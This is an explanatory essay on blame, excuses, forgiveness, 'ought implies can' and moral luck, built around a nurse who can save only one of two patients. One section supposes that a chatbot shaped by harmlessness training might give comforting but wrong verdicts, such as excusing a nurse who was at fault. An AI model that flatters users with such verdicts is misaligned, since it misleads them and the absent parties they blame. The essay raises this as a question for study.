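# Blame, excuse and forgiveness in AI systems when harm could not be avoided

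## What do unavoidable harm, excuse, blame and forgiveness mean?

Unavoidable harm is harm that an agent could not have prevented, or could have prevented only by causing or allowing another serious harm. Doctors, drivers and soldiers all face it, and afterwards somebody usually asks whose fault it was. Philosophers treat that as a question about moral responsibility, and psychologists study how ordinary people answer it. Many people now also ask language models, which are computer systems trained on large amounts of text to reply in ordinary prose. The subject therefore covers both what a sound judgment of blame would be and what judgments language models give.

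A nurse is alone on a night ward when two patients' hearts stop at the same moment. The nurse reaches one, and the other dies. Some days later, the nurse asks a chatbot, "Was it my fault?" The answer depends on facts that this example leaves out, and there are at least five ways to fill them in.

- *Inevitable.* The second patient would have died whatever anyone did.
- *Forced choice.* The nurse could have saved either patient, but not both.
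- *Unforeseeable.* There was time to treat one patient and then the other. But the factory had put the wrong label on a sealed drug, the drug did nothing for the first patient, and by the time the nurse had restarted that heart by other means it was too late for the second.
- *Pressure.* The nurse could have got to the second patient in time, but a superior on the telephone gave an order to stay with the first.
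- *Self-made trap.* The nurse had left the ward against the rules, and came back to find both hearts stopped and time to save only one.

Only the inevitable and forced-choice versions clearly fit the definition of unavoidable harm. In the unforeseeable version, the nurse was physically able to pick up a different ampoule but had no reason to. In the pressure version, the nurse could have disobeyed. In the self-made trap, the nurse could still have avoided the harm at two in the morning, but not at three. A nurse who does not know that the second patient was beyond help will believe they made a forced choice. Two people may therefore disagree about the nurse because one is considering what was possible and the other what seemed possible.

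### Four judgments inside one question

"Was it my fault?" could be a question about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of blaming a hurricane for a wrecked harbour and a cat for a broken vase, and nobody thinks the hurricane deserves criticism. Causing something is different from being morally responsible for it, even when a competent adult causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They clearly helped cause the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame, and the nurse with the mislabelled drug is in nearly the same position. Philosophers still argue over whether people must foresee a consequence to be responsible for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*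 treats this as one of the two main debates about what a responsible person has to know.

From here on, responsibility means being answerable for an event. It requires only that the act belongs to a person in a way that lets others reasonably expect her to answer for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* treats fault as a separate question. The nurse is answerable in all five versions, because the hospital and the family can fairly expect her to account for that night even if the second patient could not have been saved.

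To call an act wrong is to judge the act, whereas to blame someone is to judge that they deserve moral criticism for what happened. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) argue that people can call an act wrong without being able to say why, but must justify blame by citing something about the person, such as what he knew or could have prevented. Ordinary usage seems to reflect this difference. In one study they cite, fewer than 2% of lay definitions of blame mentioned the wrongness of a behaviour. An observer may therefore think that leaving the second patient was wrong, but put very little blame on a junior nurse who was under orders. Anger needs even less justification, since people get angry at the weather, and a grieving family can be furious about the death without blaming anyone.

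Punishment is a penalty that somebody with authority imposes, such as suspension or the loss of a licence. A person can deserve blame without being punished. Marcia Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, contrasts justifications and excuses, which clear a person of blame, with diplomatic immunity, which leaves a diplomat who escapes trial as blameworthy as before. Similarly, a hospital that decides to take no action against the nurse has not yet answered the nurse's question.

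### Justification and excuse

Later writers still build on the distinction between justification and excuse in J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–7). When someone is accused of doing something bad, we justify it by admitting that he did it but arguing that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. We excuse it by admitting that it was bad but arguing that it isn't fair to say flatly that he did it, perhaps because it was partly an accident or because somebody nudged him. Austin's example is a dropped tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" justifies dropping it, while "there was a wasp" only excuses it.

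Austin also noticed that the word "blame" covers two different complaints. Some people who blame the nurse disapprove of what the nurse did, and the proper reply to them is a justification. Others assume that something bad happened and want to know how responsible the nurse was for it, and they need an excuse. A chatbot that replies "You did nothing wrong" is offering a justification, while "You couldn't have known" is an excuse. Each reply fits only some versions of the case. In the forced choice, the nurse knew exactly what was happening, so "you couldn't have known" doesn't apply, and the defence has to be that going to one patient was permissible when nobody could reach both. In the case of the mislabelled drug, giving the wrong drug was a bad thing to do, and the defence is that the nurse didn't know and was not at fault for not knowing.

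The inevitable version fits neither description well. If nothing could have saved the second patient, the charge that the nurse let a patient die who could have been saved is false, and the appropriate response is to deny it. Malle and colleagues classify such denials separately from justifications and excuses.

Most excuses reduce blame less than people hope. Austin remarked that the average one gets a person only "out of the fire into the frying pan", and that clumsiness is sometimes the best defence available. In the self-made trap, "There was only time for one of them" is true of the last few minutes but doesn't explain why the ward was empty. Mitigating circumstances also lower blame without removing it. The nurse, for example, had perhaps gone to look for help that the hospital should have provided. Courts find such degrees of blame awkward because, as Austin pointed out, they have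 to choose between guilty and not guilty. People and chatbots don't have to make that choice when they assign blame in ordinary life.

Malle and colleagues propose, in their Path Model, that ordinary people judge blame in a set order. People first notice that an event broke a norm, then ask whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons, and good reasons reduce blame. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have. On this account, a justification is an acceptable reason for something done on purpose, and an excuse shows that the agent could not have prevented something unintended, or had no duty to. The model predicts whether a new fact should raise or lower blame but, as Malle and colleagues acknowledge, not by how much.

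This way of drawing the line doesn't quite match the philosophers'. Malle and colleagues class acts under duress with justifications, because the person acts on purpose and does what any reasonable person would do with such poor options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* lists coercion among the excuses, along with having no choice. Austin hedged, and wrote that someone who pleads "no choice" has "an excuse (or justification)" and may still accept responsibility. (That last remark is a good reason for treating an excuse as something that removes blame, and leaving answerability where it was.)

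The disagreement is partly about labels, but it affects how we judge the nurse under pressure. If the superior's order justified staying put, the nurse did nothing wrong. If it only excused the nurse, staying was still wrong and somebody owes the family an apology. An order over the telephone is also much weaker pressure than a threat to one's life, so it may only mitigate the nurse's blame.

### Excusing an act and exempting a person

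Peter Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, approached blame through the feelings of the people involved. He argued that much of what hurts in an injury is the attitude behind it. In his example, if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, the pain may be as sharp as if he had done it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. Resentment is a response to a lack of goodwill or regard, and pleas work by showing something about the attitude of the person who caused the injury.

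Strawson describes two kinds of plea that can reduce or remove resentment. The first kind, such as "He didn't know", "It was the only way" and "They left him no alternative", concerns the injury. These pleas show that the agent may have had all the regard for others that anyone could demand, and he still counts as a responsible adult. The second kind, such as "He's only a child" or a plea that he is seriously mentally ill, concerns the agent. These pleas present him as someone who should not be resented at all, either for the moment or for good. Philosophers now call the first kind excuses and the second exemptions, terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Gary Watson. Strawson's first group does not match Austin's category of excuses, because "It was the only way" is often a justification. Strawson groups it with ignorance because neither plea casts doubt on the person.

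The drawback of an exemption is that it goes with what Strawson called the objective attitude, which means seeing a human being as somebody to manage, treat or train. He wrote that one can talk to such a person and even negotiate, but "you cannot reason with him". Strawson also describes an intermediate group of pleas, including "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently", which exempt the agent only temporarily.

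In the forced choice, the nurse was thinking clearly and did something defensible. Suppose the chatbot still answers, "You were exhausted and in shock. Don't be so hard on yourself." This sounds kind, and in other circumstances it may be accurate. Here it rightly avoids blame but for the wrong reason, and it treats a competent professional as someone overwhelmed by events. Anyone who scores the answer only on whether it blames the nurse will miss this mistake.

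### Forgiveness

To forgive someone is to give up resentment or a claim against them for a wrong they did, without denying that it was wrong.

Because of that second condition, forgiveness seems to require a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stranger in a crowded market who deliberately treads on your foot to warn you quietly about a pickpocket. When you learn why he did it, your anger goes, but you haven't forgiven him, because there is nothing to forgive. Most philosophers think excuses have much the same effect, because a victim who accepts that the agent was not to blame no longer has any resentment to give up. A minority think that excusing and forgiving can overlap, and some psychologists count getting over a wrong in any way as forgiveness.

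The daughter of the patient who died might write to the nurse, "I forgive you." This would be generous after the self-made trap, but after the forced choice it would contain an accusation, however gently she meant it, and the nurse might reasonably feel hurt. Where there are mitigating circumstances, the daughter may be able to excuse the nurse for the part that the hospital's staffing explains and forgive the rest.

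### Why it matters what a chatbot says

Every chatbot of this kind begins as a base model, a language model that developers have trained only to predict text. They repeatedly have the model predict the next word or part of a word in a passage, compare the prediction with the real text, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. A base model given the words "Was it my fault?" may well continue with a page of a novel. Developers turn it into an assistant, called a chat-tuned model, by training it further, usually on example conversations and then on ratings of its answers by people or other models. Harmlessness training is the part of this further training that rewards answers judged unlikely to cause harm. Its obvious use is to make models refuse dangerous requests, but a rater can also judge a reply to a distressed nurse harmful. Experiments are needed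 to find out whether this distorts the model's judgments of blame.

People ask such systems for advice when they feel guilty, when someone has died, and when they are quarrelling. The nurse is one such person, but the daughter might also ask whether the hospital killed her father, and the superior might want help with a statement that blames the nurse for the death. Each of them tells the story from their own side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame notes that philosophers' examples, unlike real cases, come from an omniscient narrator.

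Between people, the accused can partly correct for this by contesting the complaint. In research that Malle and colleagues review, they did so at least to some degree 95% of the time. When someone complains about an absent third party, the listeners often take the speaker's side, and the speaker has a motive to exaggerate the harm or the bad intention. A chatbot is in the position of those listeners, and the absent party can't contest the complaint.

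Choosing a verdict by its effect on the person who hears it can produce the wrong verdict. Moritz Schlick took a related view of responsibility in 1930, holding that to ask who is responsible is just to ask where a reward or punishment would be effective. The standard objection to such views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that they can give grounds for treating people as blameworthy when everyone knows they are innocent. If the second patient was beyond help and the chatbot answers "partly", the nurse may feel guilty for years. Trying to comfort the nurse can lead to the opposite error, excusing someone who is at fault. A "no" when the nurse had in fact left the ward gives the nurse one less reason to tell the family about the absence.

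## When does being unable to avoid a harm free a person from blame?

"I couldn't have prevented it" is usually a good defence, and most people accept it if they believe it. It works less well for someone who made themselves unable to help, or who could have resisted a threat but didn't. It also sounds odd from someone who was glad to have no choice. A nurse who could reach only one of two patients may have chosen well and still feel they owe the other patient's family something.

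### From a death to a verdict

The case of the nurse with the mislabelled drug illustrates the Path Model, Malle and colleagues' account of blame.

An observer needs very little thought to notice that the death broke a norm. Even psychopaths, who care little about norms, can recognise violations and tell one sort from another. The observer then asks what caused the death and, if an agent contributed even modestly, whether it was intentional. The nurse contributed to the delay that killed the second patient, but obviously didn't mean to.

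Because the death was unintentional, the observer asks whether the nurse should have prevented it and whether the nurse could have. Malle and colleagues expect people to settle the question of duty first, since it usually takes less information. Knowing that this was the nurse on the ward is enough to establish a duty, whereas judging capacity requires information about the nurse's knowledge, skill, equipment and time. Capacity requires that the agent could have foreseen the event and was physically able to stop it. The nurse couldn't have foreseen that the drug would fail, so the model predicts little or no blame.

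The forced choice follows the other path because the nurse went to one bed on purpose, knowing what that meant for the other patient. The observer therefore asks about the nurse's reasons, finds that the nurse was saving a life, and assigns very little blame.

Because the nurse didn't want the second patient to die, an observer could also treat that death as an unintended side effect and ask about duty and capacity instead. The nurse had a duty to both patients and could have saved this one by letting the other die. The model therefore produces a sensible result only if the observer judges capacity by the options that were reasonably available, as Malle and colleagues suggest people do. A daughter who asks the nurse, "Could you have saved my father?" may get a truthful yes and wrongly conclude that the nurse is to blame.

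People don't always go through every step. For example, nobody who hears about a school shooting stops to wonder whether it was intentional. But when observers know only that an event happened, they seem to look for facts in roughly the predicted order. Guglielmo and Malle reported this in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* (2017), and found the same order under time pressure.

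The evidence that capacity matters is better than the evidence about duty, because most experiments have used agents who clearly had a duty. How much capacity people think an agent had depends partly on which alternatives come to mind. In one experiment that Malle and colleagues review, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to the option of wearing seat belts. After a death on a ward, relatives and colleagues will think of many things the nurse might have done, and each one makes the death look more preventable.

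Kelly Shaver's *The Attribution of Blame* (1985) treats freedom from coercion as one of the factors that make a person responsible, along with causing the event, intending it, foreseeing it and understanding that it was wrong. Observers judge responsibility first, then consider whether to accept a justification or an excuse. An order from a superior therefore reduces the nurse's responsibility before anyone asks whether obeying was right. The Path Model instead treats the order as one of the nurse's reasons.

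In *Judgments of Responsibility* (1995), Bernard Weiner treats control as the central question. People tend to feel sympathy for someone who could not have controlled the cause of their trouble, and anger at someone who could have. In an example from Malle and colleagues, people don't blame a person whose obesity comes from a medical condition, but they may start to if a change of diet would counteract it. Blame therefore depends on whether the person could have done something about the outcome, even if they had no control over the original cause.

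### Do people blame first and look for reasons afterwards?

On all these accounts, people establish the facts and then decide how much to blame. Mark Alicke thinks they often do the reverse. In his culpable control model, published in 2000, observers react at once to the harm and to the sort of person who caused it. They then judge the person's control in a way that supports this reaction, exaggerating the person's influence or requiring less evidence that the person foresaw the harm. If this is right, an observer who dislikes the nurse will tend to conclude that there was time to save both patients.

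Alicke's best-known experiment concerned a driver who caused an accident while speeding home to hide something from his parents. It was an anniversary present for them in one version and cocaine in the other, but the driving and the accident were the same. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on when people take a wrongdoer's mind into account, notes that participants attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness, to the driver with the cocaine.

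The two views predict different reactions to new information. If people want to blame, bad news about the agent should move them more than good news, and their first impression should be hard to shift. Monroe and Malle tested this in six experiments, published as *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame* (2019). Participants read about a violation and rated the agent's blame. They then rated it again after learning something new about the cause or the agent's state of mind. The new information was either mitigating or aggravating, and either weak or strong.

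In the first four experiments, students, internet users and members of the local community changed their blame in proportion to the strength of the new fact. They lowered it for mitigating facts about as readily as they raised it for aggravating ones, and did not stay anchored to their first rating. The fifth experiment found the same pattern when participants had to do another mental task at the same time. Kupfer and colleagues report that the sixth found a bias among strong political partisans in the United States, who reduced their blame less for a wrongdoer from the other side when they learned that the act was an accident or had a good reason, such as self-defence.

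These results are strong evidence against the idea that people generally blame first and adjust the facts to fit. They are less informative about people with a personal stake, such as bereaved relatives, who may badly want someone to have been at fault. Most participants in such experiments read about strangers and have no particular wish to see anyone blamed.

Kupfer and colleagues also describe experiments in which distraction does make people harsher. Participants with a second task could still tell that a harm was accidental, but they condemned it more than undistracted participants did. This seems to conflict with Monroe and Malle's fifth experiment. The results may differ because Monroe and Malle presented the mitigating fact separately, after participants had already judged the harm, so it was hard to overlook. In the other experiments, participants had to weigh the harm and the innocent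 intention together. Whatever the explanation, people seem able to recognize that a harm was an accident without giving that fact its proper weight.

Kupfer and colleagues argue that people consider a wrongdoer's state of mind when the benefits of doing so outweigh the effort and the social risk. For instance, people judge friends and relatives more leniently than strangers for the same act. Lack of control also greatly reduces blame for causing harm but leaves most of the praise for helping others. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people have to be more careful with blame than with praise because blame harms its target and can provoke retaliation.

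Their review emphasizes negligence. Young children and people over about 60 condemn accidents more than younger adults do, seemingly in part because they expect people to take care. Much disagreement about accidents may be about how much care people should take. Somebody who blames the nurse for the mislabelled drug may understand that the harm was unintentional but think that nurses ought to check.

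### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Philosophers have a more direct argument for excusing people who couldn't have helped. A person is to blame for failing to do something only if they ought to have done it. Nobody ought to do what they can't do. So nobody is to blame for failing to do what they couldn't do.

The second premise is the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually associate with Kant. Yishai Cohen defends a version in which an agent who ought to do something at a given moment can do it at that moment. Cohen limits the principle to objective obligations, because a person may have good reason to believe, wrongly, that they can help. By that reasoning, a nurse who doesn't know that the second patient is beyond saving may have a subjective obligation to save them.

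*Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) sets out two arguments for the principle that "ought" implies "can". The first comes from R. M. Hare, who imagined a gale driving him onto the French coast. He can't sensibly deliberate about whether to land in France, and the principle would explain why. The second is that inability excuses. If sharks would stop Aurelia from reaching a drowning man, that seems enough to show that she isn't required to save him.

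The standard counterexample is a student who has promised to hand in a paper by nine o'clock but goes to the movies instead of writing it. At three minutes to nine, the student tells the professor that there is no paper, and concludes that the obligation has lapsed because it is now impossible to produce one. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse.

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary people accept the principle that "ought implies can" by using vignettes, short written cases in which researchers change one fact at a time. In 2015, Buckwalter and Turri, in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, told participants about Walter, who promises to collect a friend from the airport but can't because he has been in a serious car accident. Participants chose between four combinations of obligation and ability, and 80% said that Walter was obligated to go but physically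 unable to. In a later experiment with the same story, they asked some participants about blame instead of obligation, and 97% of that group chose "not blameworthy" and "not able". Buckwalter and Turri suggested that ordinary people reject "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

They also measured how much a person's ability to prevent a harm affects blame. In one vignette, a man alone in a park sees a girl fall into a pond. Some participants read that he could swim well enough to save her, and others that his legs had suddenly become paralysed. Participants rated his blame for her death on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who had also answered a question about moral obligation, average blame was 4.05 when he could save her and 2.03 when he could not. Among those who had answered one about legal obligation, the averages were 4.59 and 1.85. The excuse effect, which is the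 fall in a judge's blame when a harm changes from avoidable to unavoidable, was therefore between two and three points.

The excuse works only if the person assigning blame believes that the agent really was unable to avoid the harm. In another version, Walter can't go to the airport because he has clinical depression. Participants read that he was psychologically unable to go, but only 32% agreed that he was literally unable, and average blame was 4.49, compared with 1.95 after the car accident. People might likewise be less understanding of a nurse who froze with panic than of one who had broken a leg.

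In a 2017 reply, *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa argue that the question about obligation was misleading. A person can choose "obligated but not able" without thinking that the obligation survived the accident, because the phrase also summarizes a story in which someone makes a promise and then has an accident. When Kurthy and colleagues repeated the original question, 88% chose that answer. When they changed the wording to "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5% chose the version that conflicts with the principle. Of 31 participants who had chosen the original answer, 23 said no when asked whether Walter was still under the obligation after he became unable to fulfil it.

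With a clearer design, 126 of 127 participants said Walter no longer had to go. Agreement was lower when more was at stake, at 86% for a playground worker whose sudden paralysis stops him removing broken glass and 73% for a paralysed man who sees a child drowning. About half of the eleven people who thought this second man still had an obligation seem not to have believed he was paralysed, and told him to overcome his fear.

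This is a convincing criticism of the original question, but it doesn't deal with cases like the student's. In *Blame, Not Ability, Impacts Moral "Ought" Judgments for Impossible Actions*, Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) asked participants about Adams, who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version of the story, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until it is too late. Participants were asked whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet his friend at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% said no, but 60% said yes when Adams had stayed at home on purpose, although he was just as unable to get there.

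In *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) conclude that the meanings of "ought" and "can" alone don't make the principle true. Nobody who understands "bachelor" would call Pat a bachelor while knowing that Pat isn't male, but many competent speakers say that Adams ought to do what he can't. One participant wrote, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to". Henne and colleagues think philosophers have confused "ought" with blame because, in most familiar cases, a person who can't do something also isn't to blame for not doing it.

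A second experiment by the same group offers weaker support. Among participants who agreed that Adams could not keep his promise, judgments of "ought" correlated with blame (r = 0.24) but not with ability (r = 0.07). Even the correlation with blame is weak. Because these participants all denied that Adams could go, their ratings of his ability varied little, which makes a correlation with ability harder to detect. This can't fully explain the result, however, because the same ability ratings did correlate with blame.

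Kurthy and colleagues reply that Adams behaves so strangely that participants may have misunderstood the question. They add that the principle could still describe how people normally think about obligation, even if it has exceptions for people who cause their own inability.

Bradley's solution is that "ought" has several uses and implies "can" in only some of them. When people use the word to state an ideal, they can say that a student ought to hand in a paper even if the student has been in a coma for a month. When people are deciding what to do next, "ought" does imply "can", and telling the student to hand in the paper is useless advice. When people are assigning blame, Bradley holds that "ought" implies "can" unless the agent is to blame for the inability.

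This accounts for most of the experimental results, and I think it is the best available explanation of why both sides find their own examples so obvious.

The rule for blame doesn't settle every case, because the agent may be to blame for having become unable to avoid the harm.

For Walter, at least, the dispute makes little practical difference. Buckwalter and Turri think he was still obligated after the accident, and Kurthy and colleagues think he wasn't, but participants in both teams' studies hardly blamed him.

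### People who would have done it anyway

Harry Frankfurt, in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), argued that a person can be responsible for an action even if they couldn't have done otherwise. In his main example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will take control if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to perform the action, so Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have avoided the action, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt concluded that inability excuses people only when they acted as they did *because* they couldn't do otherwise.

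Critics have asked how Black knows what Jones is going to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then the decision was already determined, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently. Frankfurt's defenders have built more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether any succeed.

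Failures to act are more relevant to the nurse. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to bother, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. They hold that he isn't responsible for failing to save the child, though he may well be responsible for failing to try. Suppose the second patient was beyond help, but the nurse didn't know it and stayed away out of dislike. The nurse didn't let a patient die who could have been saved, but is to blame for deciding not to try, even though trying would have failed.

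In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley tested how ordinary people judge someone who wants to do what he is forced to do. In their story, Bill has discovered that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize the plane all three are on and order Bill to shoot Frank. In some versions Bill is horrified, and in others he welcomes the opportunity. The researchers also varied the pressure on him, up to a drug that made disobeying impossible. Participants held Bill more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, even when he had no other option.

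This result seems to support Frankfurt's view, but it has other possible explanations. A man who is glad to shoot his friend has a bad character, and participants may have used the question about responsibility to express their disapproval of him. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought badly of someone who *wanted* to kill one person to save others, even though they judged the killing to be right. Alicke would expect such dislike to affect judgments of responsibility too.

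### Orders and threats

The superior's order to stay with the first patient probably only reduces the nurse's blame, and reduces it less if the order was obviously wrong. But if the superior knew more about the two patients, obeying may have been justified. The superior is also answerable. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people expected those higher in a hierarchy to do more to prevent harm, and blamed them more when it occurred.

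The case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, shows how difficult this becomes when the threat is extreme and the victims will die anyway. He took part in shooting prisoners near Srebrenica in July 1995. He said that he had refused at first, and that his commander had told him to join the prisoners if he felt sorry for them. In 1997 the appeals judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided by three votes to two that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, although it could reduce the sentence. Antonio Cassese, one of the two dissenters, argued that it could be a defence where the victims would have died whatever the soldier did. Erdemović eventually received a five-year sentence.

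The majority treated the threat as a mitigating circumstance, whereas Cassese thought that inevitability could be decisive. Ordinary people also seem to give inevitability some weight. In *Who Shalt Not Kill?* (2008), Moore, Clark and Kane gave participants 24 dilemmas and asked how appropriate it would be to kill one person to save others. Participants found killing more appropriate when the victim would have died anyway.

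This judgment, made before anyone had acted, was about what it would be right to do and doesn't directly measure blame. Kupfer and colleagues report that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the agent's state of mind, while blame and punishment also depend on what the agent caused. So someone could think Erdemović had no better option and still blame him for the deaths. Moore and colleagues' participants were also choosing whether to kill to save others, whereas Erdemović could save only his own life by firing.

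### The self-made trap

The nurse who left the ward against the rules returned with only enough time to save one patient. As with Adams and the student, the inability is real, but it began with the nurse's own choice.

Philosophers usually handle such cases by tracing the blame back to the earlier choice. Bradley relies on the principle that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of what they do. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is to blame because he could have decided not to drive. Similarly, the nurse is to blame for leaving, and for the death to the extent that it was a foreseeable result. Walking out on two patients with unstable hearts is much worse than walking out on a ward where everyone was expected to go home the next day.

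Tracing blame back to an earlier choice can be hard to justify when the person could not reasonably have foreseen the result. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas points out that we often hold people responsible in such cases. His example is a man who treats his employees cruelly because, as a teenager, he set out to become more like the unpleasant boys he admired. At that age he could hardly have predicted how he would treat his employees. If we still blame him, something other than tracing must explain why.

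The nurse's case is easier because only an hour separates the choice from the death, but there are still two acts to judge. Leaving the ward was wrong. Once the nurse was back and nobody could reach both patients, going to one was as defensible as it would have been for a nurse who had never left. It may be hard to tell someone in distress, "You made the right choice at the bedside, but you shouldn't have been away," but saying both is more accurate than saying only one.

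Some legal rules draw a similar line. Under the American Model Penal Code, a draft code on which many states have based their criminal laws, a person can sometimes justify causing a harm by showing that it prevented a greater one. But a person who carelessly created the situation cannot use that defence against a charge that requires only carelessness. The law can thus punish the carelessness without treating the final choice as a deliberate crime.

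The experiments on self-made inability don't quite match the nurse's case. Adams stayed at home because he wanted to miss the lunch, but few people who leave a ward want a patient to die. Participants who refused to excuse Adams may have been reacting to his bad faith. A vignette in which he lost track of the time would better test how people judge ordinary carelessness.

### When the right choice leaves something owed

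In the forced choice, the nurse did nothing wrong beforehand and had a good reason for going to one patient. Many people still feel that the second patient had a claim on the nurse that did not disappear. Philosophers call what remains "moral residue".

Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), showed why this is a problem for the principle that "ought" implies "can". The nurse ought to save the first patient and ought to save the second, so it seems to follow that the nurse ought to save both. But the nurse can't save both, so by the principle it is false that the nurse ought to. We could avoid this contradiction by denying that the nurse really had both obligations, or by rejecting the principle. Williams instead rejected the step from "ought to do each" to "ought to do both".

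Williams compared conflicting obligations to conflicting desires. When I discover that two of my beliefs can't both be true, I have a reason to give one up. But if I want two things and can have only one, I may still want the other after I have chosen. Williams thought obligations often persist in the same way, so a person who acts for the best can reasonably regret what they left undone.

In one experiment by Kurthy and colleagues, a lifeguard named Jessica sees two swimmers in trouble and can't save both. A clear majority of participants said that she was not obligated to save both, and most of the nine who disagreed seemed to mean that she should at least try. This result supports "ought implies can", but it isn't evidence against Williams, who also denied that someone in her position ought to save both. Testing his view would require asking participants whether she still owed something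 to the swimmer she didn't reach. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that dilemmas are agonising because both obligations persist.

Opponents of moral residue accept that the nurse will feel terrible but deny that this reveals an unmet obligation. A decent person regrets even a death they had no part in, and people can feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. On this view, the nurse had a single obligation, to save one of the two patients, and fulfilled it. The nurse may still feel agent-regret, the regret of having caused a harm even without fault, but feeling it does not mean that the nurse broke an obligation.

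The objection is strong against anyone who treats the feeling itself as proof, but residue also shows in what people think the nurse should do next. If I break a promise to meet you because I stopped to help an injured stranger, I have acted rightly but still owe you an explanation. It would be strange for the nurse to tell the second family only that it was very sad, as a passer-by might. The nurse seems to owe them at least an honest account of the choice. None of this requires blame, since a person can have an unmet obligation without deserving criticism for it.

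Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), argued that moral dilemmas don't show that our moral rules are inconsistent. She compared moral rules to those of a simple card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. Players can follow both rules in many deals, but the rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two. Moral rules are consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible situation, even if they can't in the actual one.

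Marcus concluded from this that if both obligations are real, people have a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often. At three in the morning, the nurse could do nothing about being the only one on the ward, but the people who wrote the rota could have scheduled a second nurse. Investigators who clear the nurse should still ask them why they didn't.

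## Does a bad outcome add to the blame, in people and in models?

Suppose a second nurse also leaves a night ward for an hour against the rules, and no patient is harmed. Both nurses took the same risk for the same reason, but a patient died while the first nurse was away. Many people would blame the first nurse more, although neither nurse controlled whether a patient's heart stopped.

What a person deserves seems to depend on things outside their control, a problem philosophers call moral luck. The name comes from two 1976 papers titled "Moral Luck", one by Bernard Williams and one by Thomas Nagel. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) uses a version of the usual example, a pair of drunk drivers. Sally and John both drink too much at a bar and drive home. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies. John drank just as much, but nobody gets in his way.

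The control principle, which philosophers trace to Kant, holds that people are morally responsible only for what is under their control, so we shouldn't judge two people differently when only luck separates them. Sally and John made the same decision in the same condition, so the principle implies that Sally did nothing worse than John, even though she seems to have.

The control principle also explains why many excuses work, including the nurse's excuse that the drug was mislabelled. Anyone who gives up the principle to condemn Sally needs another reason to excuse the nurse.

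Nagel thought that luck also affects which situations people face and what sort of character they have. Most nurses never have to choose between two dying patients, so they never have the chance to choose badly. Psychologists have mostly studied luck in how an act turns out, which philosophers call resultant luck. They measure an outcome effect, which is the difference in blame between two agents who acted alike but got different results.

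### Replies to the puzzle

"The Case Against Moral Luck", a 2007 paper by David Enoch and Andrei Marmor, denies that Sally deserves more blame than John. People who take this view have to explain why she seems to deserve more. One explanation is that we confuse blame with punishment, which may reasonably depend on other things, such as what will deter drivers. Another, from Michael Zimmerman, is that Sally is to blame for more things than John, a death as well as driving drunk, but she is not to blame to a greater degree.

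Other philosophers accept that luck matters. They hold that Sally killed a child, and that people must answer partly for what they have actually done. This view requires giving up the control principle, or at least allowing large exceptions to it. Williams wrote that accepting such luck "cannot leave the concept of morality where it was". Victor Kumar defends a more limited version, which concerns punishment.

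Norvin Richards suggested in 1986 that luck affects only what we know about people. We can rarely tell how drunk a driver was or how carefully he was watching the road, and a crash is evidence about both. Courts usually try to limit the influence of outcomes on juries, but Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* argues that a bad outcome can be proper evidence because it can be a sign of a bad decision. On this view, John may deserve as much blame as Sally but was lucky not to be found out.

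I think this is right about many real cases. But if the story says that the drivers were equally drunk and equally careful, there is nothing left to infer from the crash, so it can't justify treating them differently. Showing people both stories side by side therefore helps distinguish those who accept moral luck, who should still blame Sally more, from those who were only using the crash as evidence, who should not.

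### One mother or two

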